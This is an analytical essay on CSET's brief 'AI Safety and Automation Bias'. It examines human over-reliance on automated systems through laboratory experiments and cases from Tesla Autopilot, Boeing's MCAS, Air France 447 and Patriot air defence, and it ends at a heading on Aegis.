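# CSET's "AI Safety and Automation Bias" and human over-reliance on AI

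## What the brief argues and what automation bias means

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that putting a person in charge of an automated system cannot prevent every accident, because people come to rely on such systems more than they should. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the brief in November 2024 with the subtitle "The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop". A human in the loop is a person who must approve what a system does, or who can stop it. This arrangement is a standard answer to worries about AI in weapons, hospitals and public offices.

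Kahn and colleagues argue that over-reliance has causes that people can find and address, in the user, in the technical design and in the organisation that runs the system. They do not propose removing the person from the process. Their claim that human approval does not prevent every accident is modest, and one well-documented accident is enough to prove it. The policy recommendations depend on their further claim that over-reliance is a tractable problem. Supporting that claim requires evidence that some change in training, design or policy has led people to make fewer errors.

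### Over-reliance, aversion and calibration

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistakes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as when a nurse overlooks a falling pulse that the monitor did not flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice or output, such as when a doctor prescribes the dose that the software suggested even though the patient's chart rules it out. The doctor's software is a decision support system, which recommends an answer or action that a person may accept or reject.

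People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a system's advice despite good reason to follow it. Designers and employers should want calibrated reliance, where people rely on a system as much as its actual accuracy in the situation justifies.

Frequent agreement with a machine is therefore not in itself over-reliance. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A careful operator could catch 30 of those errors, but nobody in the operator's position could detect the other 20. The table compares four hypothetical operators, assuming that overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct one introduces an error.

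| Operator | Outputs accepted | Catchable errors missed (of 30) | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks now and then | 985 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Relies as far as is justified | 970 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Distrusts the system | 870 | 0 | 100 | 120 |

The measure of automation bias is the share of the 30 catchable errors that the operator accepts. The 950 correct outputs don't count toward it, because the operator should accept all of them. Agreement rates are a poor guide for the same reason. A perfect supervisor agrees with this system 97% of the time, compared with 100% for one who never looks. The distrustful operator shows no automation bias but still finishes with the most wrong results, so a remedy that simply makes people suspicious can do more harm than the bias.

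Calculating that share requires knowing how many errors people caught and how many a careful person could have caught. An accident report contains neither number, because investigators start from an error that got through. The brief's main cases are nearly all accidents, so they can show how over-reliance comes about but not how common it is. Measuring that requires experiments, in which researchers plant the errors and can count them.

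### Where the concept comes from

Mosier and Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996, according to Goddard, who reviewed the literature in a 2012 thesis on prescribing software. They used it to describe people taking a machine's prompts as a mental short cut instead of looking for information and weighing it carefully themselves. Their definition concerns what a person does, whereas Kahn and colleagues ask whether the person relies on the machine too much. A pilot who skips a check on a system that is almost never wrong shows the bias in the older sense, but perhaps not in the newer one.

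In an early study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. The pilots were also prone to "remember" expected confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason for caution about what operators tell investigators after an accident.

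A trial from the same line of research suggests how strong the effect can be. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco who received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study mentioned in the article, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

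None of this shows that the automation caused the lapses, since people also miss things when they work unaided. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore compared the same task with and without a computer aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in full. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. There were 100 such events over the eight flights.

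Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. On six events it stayed silent, and on six others it gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always right, so anyone who looked could have caught all twelve failures. The aided students missed 2.44 of the six silent events on average, or 41%. The students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. (Skitka's discussion puts their accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but her own averages give 59%.)

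In the 1999 paper, Skitka found that students with the computer aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, while students without it handled 83.68. The abstract says the students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed. The aided group gained about 11 events where the aid was right and lost a little over two where it was silent. The totals imply that it lost nearly four more where the aid was wrong. The aided students plainly over-relied on the computer and still did better overall, so whether people lean too heavily on a tool is a separate question from whether they should have it. These totals count every event equally, however, and in a cockpit some errors are more serious than others.

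The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it without checking the gauges would have scored 88. The actual score of 88.67 means that human supervision, even with perfect instruments available, added less than one correct response per hundred events.

The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so telling them the true figure would have raised their opinion of it. Students who made more errors tended to believe more strongly that the aid made responses more accurate, and to be more willing to leave responsibility to it (the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). People's estimates of a machine's reliability may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they will watch it.

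The next large body of evidence came from medicine. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and research on human–computer interaction. According to Ethical Psychology (2026), their pooled result was that wrong advice from clinical decision support systems raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if clinicians would otherwise have decided 20 cases in 100 wrongly, bad advice would bring the number to about 25. The 26% is not comparable with the 65% in the flight experiment, because the 65% is the share of wrong instructions that students obeyed.

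These studies used students in a laboratory, pilots in 1990s simulators and clinical software that is now well over a decade old. The concept originated in them, and they show that an aid can cause lapses that would not otherwise occur. They do not measure how often people make errors when working with present-day AI, although reviewers such as Conti and Romeo (2025) have since extended the term to it.

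### The framework and its recommendations

Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three levels, and they choose a case and make a recommendation for each.

The user level covers what people know about a technology, how much experience they have with it, and how much they trust the system and themselves. The case study is Tesla's driver assistance features, which steer, brake or accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for user understanding. Developers and vendors would have to explain their systems clearly, and organisations and governments might have to create qualification regimes, with requalification where the technology requires it.

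A second experiment in Skitka's report gives some idea of how much such standards could achieve. It used the same simulator and 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions, others that they *must*, and a third group were taught about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the "must" group 3.31 and the group taught about the bias 2.59. Explaining the bias thus cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the first group, but it did not reduce errors of omission. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did the word "Verify" beside every instruction on the screen.

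A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects both experts and novices. The two findings are compatible, because a one-third reduction in errors still leaves two-thirds of them. The kind of training may also matter. Goddard cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who experienced rare automation failures during training were less complacent about checking the automation. There is therefore better evidence for a qualification standard that includes practice with failures than for one that tests whether users have read the manual.

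At the level of technical design, the causes are the system's overall design, its interface and the feedback it gives. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus and Boeing, which take opposite approaches to whether a pilot may override the computer's limits, and find neither approach superior. They recommend that manufacturers keep to one design philosophy, justify any departure from it, and make the departure clear to people who already know the older system. Good experimental evidence shows that design affects reliance. In laboratory studies of aids for identifying friend and foe, which Goddard also reviews, people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer with information about its reliability. These studies support attention to the interface, but they did not test the value of keeping to one design philosophy, for which the brief relies on its accident cases.

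The organisational level covers training, procedures, doctrine and incentives. The brief's case study compares two similar air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which the services ran under very different rules. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations fit their policies to what the technology can do and to their own priorities, and review those policies regularly as the technology changes. They also suggest drawing principles from "high-reliability organisations", a term that researchers first applied to aircraft carriers. Experiments on accountability, one of the simpler things an organisation can impose, give mixed results. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in the 1998 experiment, but Goddard reports a later study by Skitka and colleagues in which people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less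 automation bias.

### What the brief leaves out, and how far it stretches the term

Kahn and colleagues accept that time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress can also worsen or reduce automation bias, and that designers and trainers should allow for them. They treat these factors as beyond the brief's scope.

This is a large omission. In one study that Goddard collects, people under time pressure cross-checked less. In another, on aviation, they searched for less information and diagnosed problems less accurately. Auditors relied more on a decision aid when they were short of time. The 2010 review likewise found complacency where several tasks competed for the operator's attention. A well-trained operator with a good display and sensible rules may still have only seconds to decide, which may be too little time to check anything. Kahn and colleagues cite extreme stress as part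 of the explanation for the Aegis accident, so the factor they exclude contributed to one of their own cases.

Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues use the term "automation bias" broadly. One of their examples is the UK Post Office scandal. They report that a faulty accounting system, which used no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches, for embezzlement. They count this as automation bias because people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

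The example fits the definition, since people trusted a machine's output against contrary evidence. But unlike a pilot responding to a false fire warning, the people who brought the prosecutions were not approving outputs in real time and had every opportunity to investigate further. A researcher on the case, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called it "a scandal about the gross failure of management". If the term is used this broadly, it covers any misplaced institutional trust in a computer and no longer distinguishes a person who failed to check from an organisation that may have had its own reasons not to.

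Two other views compete with the brief's. The first is that a human approver is no real safeguard, because people approve what the machine proposes. Kahn and colleagues quote another researcher who calls a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system". The second is that people reject good machine advice at least as often as they accept bad advice, because they expect a machine to be right and stop trusting it once they have seen it fail.

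## Drivers and pilots: how user knowledge and design affect reliance

Drivers are rarely taught how to use driver assistance. They buy a new car that can steer itself and learn by trial what it will do. Software updates then add functions, with written notes but no exam. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers misunderstood or misused such systems after only a few encounters. They also cite a study suggesting that people who start with a more capable system carry their trust over to weaker ones, and evidence that a little familiarity with a technology can make people overconfident in it. On this account, drivers form a wrong idea of the system well before any crash, and each uneventful trip seems to confirm it.

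The brief's example is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that adapts to the traffic ahead with automatic steering within the lane. It is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested it and wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was "not a recommended use". The anecdote supports the brief's diagnosis better than its remedy, because McNeill looked away from the road even though few drivers can have been better informed.

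### The 2016 crash

A few weeks after that test, on May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Kahn and colleagues, Autopilot failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. They also state as fact that he was watching a film, but the trade magazine Automotive Fleet attributes that detail to the truck driver, who told a reporter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, found only that the driver had apparently been distracted for at least seven seconds. It identified no pattern of defects and closed the case, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

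The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, went further in 2017. It blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. It also held that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage for so long. The crash fits the definition of an error of omission because the system raised no alarm about the truck and the Tesla driver did nothing. But the investigators attributed his over-reliance partly to the design, which the brief treats as a separate level.

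### Nearly a thousand crashes

Kahn and colleagues mention that NHTSA examined nearly a thousand crashes. The breakdown in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows that many of them had little to do with over-reliance.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Of which fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
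| Driver apparently switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Car was running a test version of "Full Self-Driving" | 75 | 1 |
| Cause unclear, another vehicle at fault, or Autopilot unrelated or not fully on | 377 | 15 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence of over-reliance. For 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers never braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's checks for attention, so passing the checks did not mean that a driver was paying attention.

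The group that switched off the steering by accident is harder to classify. A firm tug on the wheel cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, and the car then drifted out of its lane. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes closely, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds of the override. Those drivers may have been relying on a function that was no longer on. Even a driver who understands what the system can do can be mistaken about what it is doing at that moment.

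Like other accident records, these figures cannot be used to measure how often drivers over-rely on the system. NHTSA also warned that Tesla does not learn of every crash, because the company mostly receives data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Unlike Skitka's flight experiment, NHTSA's data had no unaided comparison group. Drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too, so it is unclear how many of the 211 crashes would have happened anyway.

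NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak check on attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. If a Tesla driver steered a little by hand, the automatic steering switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed, so Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors generally use words like "assist". Most of the problems NHTSA found were in the design, although the brief discusses Tesla under user knowledge, and a better-informed driver would still have had the same weak monitoring.

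### A recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every US model with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the automated steering easier to switch on and off, added checks when drivers turned it on, and suspended it for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the remedy included no training or certification, only a text summary that owners could skip.

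Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could readily reverse it. The regulator also tested updated cars with the cabin camera obscured and could not identify a difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate, because nobody has published how many crashes to expect without it. The test result is stronger evidence against the fix, since it suggests that one of the main protections had not changed for drivers whose camera is covered.

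NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to this inquiry. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars as having received the update by January 2026. That is nearly 99%, an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures installation, not drivers' attention. In March 2026 the regulator moved a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving to an "engineering analysis", a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

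### The Benavides case

A lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows in much more detail what one driver knew. George McGee was driving home on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S ran through a T-intersection at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

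Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the agreed and disputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding a 45 mph limit that Autopilot imposed on such roads, and the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would therefore not brake. In the 66 seconds between that alert and the crash, the only other alert was a visual warning 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound a warning or brake. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed.

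In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Tesla calls each lockout a "strikeout". He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software also let him use it on the road where he crashed.

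McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that spotting stop signs was his job. Whether he also expected it to stop for a parked vehicle is in dispute. The plaintiffs pointed to his testimony that he did, and at trial he said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public, *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, 2025). If he did expect the car to stop, this was automation bias in the full sense, because an alert and 23 strikeouts had given him evidence to the contrary. But on the night of the crash, he mainly told the emergency operator and the police that he had dropped his phone and looked down. Tesla's lawyer argued that the phone alone caused the crash, and noted that McGee had passed the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. The plaintiffs' own expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left the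 phone alone in a car without Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla had won two earlier trials in California by blaming the driver (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025).

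Tesla has appealed. In a filing supporting the company, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Autopilot met industry standards, that Tesla kept improving its warnings, and that a driver who ignored them bore most of the fault. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla's appeal, lists the case as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

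Even if the verdict survives, it settles less than its size suggests. The plaintiffs tried the case on strict liability, which concerns the state of the product, so the jury did not have to decide what McGee believed. The victims were also bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Regulators have separately pursued Tesla over its marketing of Autopilot. Tesla avoided a halt to its California sales over that marketing, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

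### Hard limits and soft limits

Airline pilots are a harder test for the brief's argument. They train for years and their employers examine them regularly, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their over-reliance on automation. Kahn and colleagues use them to argue that a badly designed interface can mislead even well-trained users.

An Airbus aircraft has hard limits. Its computers block any command that would take the aircraft outside the range of speeds, angles and loads that the manufacturer considers safe. A Boeing has soft limits. The aircraft warns the pilot, and the controls may resist, but the pilot can still go beyond the safe range. Airbus's approach protects passengers from a pilot's mistake, as long as the computers have correct information. Boeing's approach lets the pilot overrule a computer that is wrong, at the risk that the pilot is mistaken.

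Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches are safe when a manufacturer applies them consistently. As evidence, they note that flying is very safe and that nearly every large passenger plane in the Western world comes from one of the two companies. This makes it unlikely that either approach is disastrous, but it does not show that consistency is what makes them safe. To support that claim, they cite accidents in which, they argue, consistency or communication failed.

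### MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

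On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. Soon after take-off, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered with the switches on his control column, but about five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It had assumed that if the system activated wrongly, a crew would recognise a runaway tail trim, a known fault, and cut the power to the trim motor with two switches. When Boeing tested that assumption, it did not simulate the sensor failure itself, which also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The brief by Kahn and colleagues quotes the NTSB's finding that the pilots' responses "did not match the assumptions" on which Boeing had based its hazard ratings.

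The two crashes, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues attribute that total to the two crashes "plus a third incident" in another aircraft. But the third incident involved the same Lion Air plane a day before its crash, and nobody died. That crew found the cut-out switches and landed safely.

It is hard to call the pilots' behavior over-trust, because they fought the automation, without knowing what it was. Boeing put too much confidence in a single sensor and in how quickly a startled crew would diagnose an unfamiliar failure. According to the brief, design shapes how people can use and rely on automation, whatever their attitude. That is true, and MCAS is strong evidence for the brief's main thesis, because pilots with full authority to override a system tried to do so and failed. But it shows that a human in the loop can fail for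 reasons other than automation bias.

The case also supports the recommendation on consistent design. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that cut-out for MCAS, so an experienced 737 pilot's natural reaction no longer worked. Any over-reliance by the pilots was on the new aircraft behaving like the old one, as Boeing had led them to expect.

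After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded crews of the cut-out procedure, but this was not enough. The Ethiopian crew used it but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at their speed. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing eventually required more training and also changed the software, which now compares both sensors and acts only once for each event.

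### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The flight controls also switched to a back-up mode that had no hard limit against stalling.

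The speed readings returned within about a minute, and the aircraft could have kept flying level. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The measured airspeed then fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

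Kahn and colleagues blame human error and a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to recognise. They also report a concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots dependent on automation and eroded their skill. Because automated aircraft so rarely need pilots to intervene, pilots get little practice at it, and the few situations that do require it are the hardest. French investigators also cited a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

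Most of this is not automation bias either. An alert had told the crew that the autopilot was off, and they disregarded a correct warning, whereas an error of omission requires that the warning be missing. The exception is the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows the pilot where to steer. It kept disappearing and coming back, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The investigators thought it might have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing. Following it would have been an error of commission, but no recording can establish what the pilot was looking at. He may also have assumed that an Airbus would prevent a stall, as it would have a minute earlier, but that is conjecture.

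Loss of skill is a different problem from automation bias, and counting the errors a person could have caught but didn't would not detect it. A pilot who has forgotten how to recover from a stall can no longer catch that failure, so it isn't counted. Someone who has lost enough skill could therefore score perfectly and still be of no use in an emergency.

A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023, but prosecutors appealed, so the acquittal may not be the final ruling on the companies' liability.

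### What follows for training and design

McGee would probably have passed most of any test set under the brief's proposed qualification standard, because he said he knew that the car did not drive itself and that he was responsible for it. A question about parked cars might have revealed one dangerous belief, if he really held it. McNeill would have passed the whole test. Knowing the rule does little to help a driver who has come to believe, after months of smooth driving, that breaking it is safe.

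A stricter design would have depended less on McGee's understanding. If a strikeout had barred him from Autopilot until the end of the journey, he would have been steering himself when he reached the intersection. If Tesla had confined the feature to the roads named in its manual, he could not have used it there. He might still have reached for the phone, but he would have known that nothing else was steering, and most drivers in that position look up sooner.

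The case for training is stronger for pilots, provided that the training consists of practice. The Air France crew needed practice flying by hand at altitude with false speed readings and the stall warning sounding. Consistent design would also have to cover such moments. The brief discusses consistency mainly between an old model and its upgrade, but the A330's control rules changed in mid-flight, when its pilots were busiest. A new software version is an obvious occasion for the requalification that the brief suggests, but manual skill fades even when nothing in the cockpit has changed, so pilots also need to requalify at regular intervals.

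## Patriot and Aegis: organisational rules and the limits of human approval

Armed forces control the users of their systems more tightly than carmakers or airlines do. They choose the operators, set their training and decide which steps the computer may take on its own. Kahn and colleagues therefore take their organisational case from two US military systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both use radar to find and track aircraft and missiles, and guide interceptor missiles to the target.

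Each engagement involves deciding what the object is and whether to fire at it. The evidence used to identify the object includes its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. On either system, the crew can make both decisions or leave them to the computer.

| Who does what | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
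|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the object | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies it by preset criteria | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| The computer picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

Patriot and Aegis have such similar settings that Kahn and colleagues treat them as near-equivalents and attribute the differences in their use to the Army and the Navy. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a single radar track and warned them in its training material that equipment fails. In the brief's terms, the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human, and both services shot down aircraft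 by mistake.

A person who authorises every shot may still let the computer decide which targets are hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can approve firing at a target without checking whether the computer was right to label it hostile.

### Three incidents in Iraq

Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 22, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing the pilot. In the third, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The US Army identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and reports no casualties. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked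 the fighter first, which may have provoked the attack. But no Patriot operator approved a shot, so the incident is not evidence that operators trusted the system too much.

The Tornado was returning to a base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's rules allowed it to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that this misidentification was the immediate cause, and that the failure of the Tornado's IFF had contributed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected the IFF had lost power, and that the Tornado's crew had apparently seen no sign of the fault. The British inquiry also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training.

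Accounts differ on whether a person approved that shot. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn and colleagues write that in "some of the incidents" the mode was semi-automatic and a person confirmed the engagement. That could be true only of the Tornado, because the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. FlightGlobal's phrase "autonomous mode" doesn't settle this, because it refers to the battery's communications and probably means it was working without its usual links to headquarters.

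If an operator did approve the shot, the approval was an error of commission. It is less clear whether a careful operator would have caught the mistake, because the computer had labelled the object a missile and the aircraft's transponder could provide no evidence against the label.

The sequence of events in the second shootdown is clearer. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human factors, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."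 He meant the crews to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor was launched at the false track and hit the F/A-18.

The Army had added this human step to prevent another accident. It failed because the tactical director did not know, or did not remember, what his order would set off. He was confused about the mode, much like the Tesla drivers who had switched off the steering without realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army taught them.

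### Doctrine, drills and trust

Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which came from Safeguard. That 1970s system was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a target was much less likely. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners and allied jets. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode. Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War changed that, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army then came to trust the mode generally, while reducing its crews' experience and training. He had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

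Other evidence supports his account, which matters because someone who predicted an accident has a reason to find that it happened as predicted. The Army's board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills". The Army acknowledged in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had become worse at keeping track of aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and ran Patriot largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in the war, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

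Nearly all of those flights passed safely, which helps explain the crews' trust, since most would never have seen the system make a dangerous mistake. But Patriot was far less reliable when it fired. According to the US Army Research Laboratory, two of eleven engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. An operator's general impression of the system was therefore a bad guide to whether to let it fire.

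The first shortfall that the Defense Science Board listed was the military IFF system, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The second was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Training came only third, alongside displays and software. A more sceptical operator would still have had a transponder that didn't answer and a weak link to headquarters. The board nevertheless recommended more operator control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

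More human control also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Patriot units did not fire again during the war, and fortunately there were no more missiles to stop, so the rule was never tested against one.

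The Army changed its training, and instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 Hawley still thought the courses were too short. Crews also moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This only weakly supports the brief's claim that over-reliance is tractable. The brief quotes Hawley's remark about poorly trained staff, but he goes further than it does. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

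### What Aegis recorded in 1988

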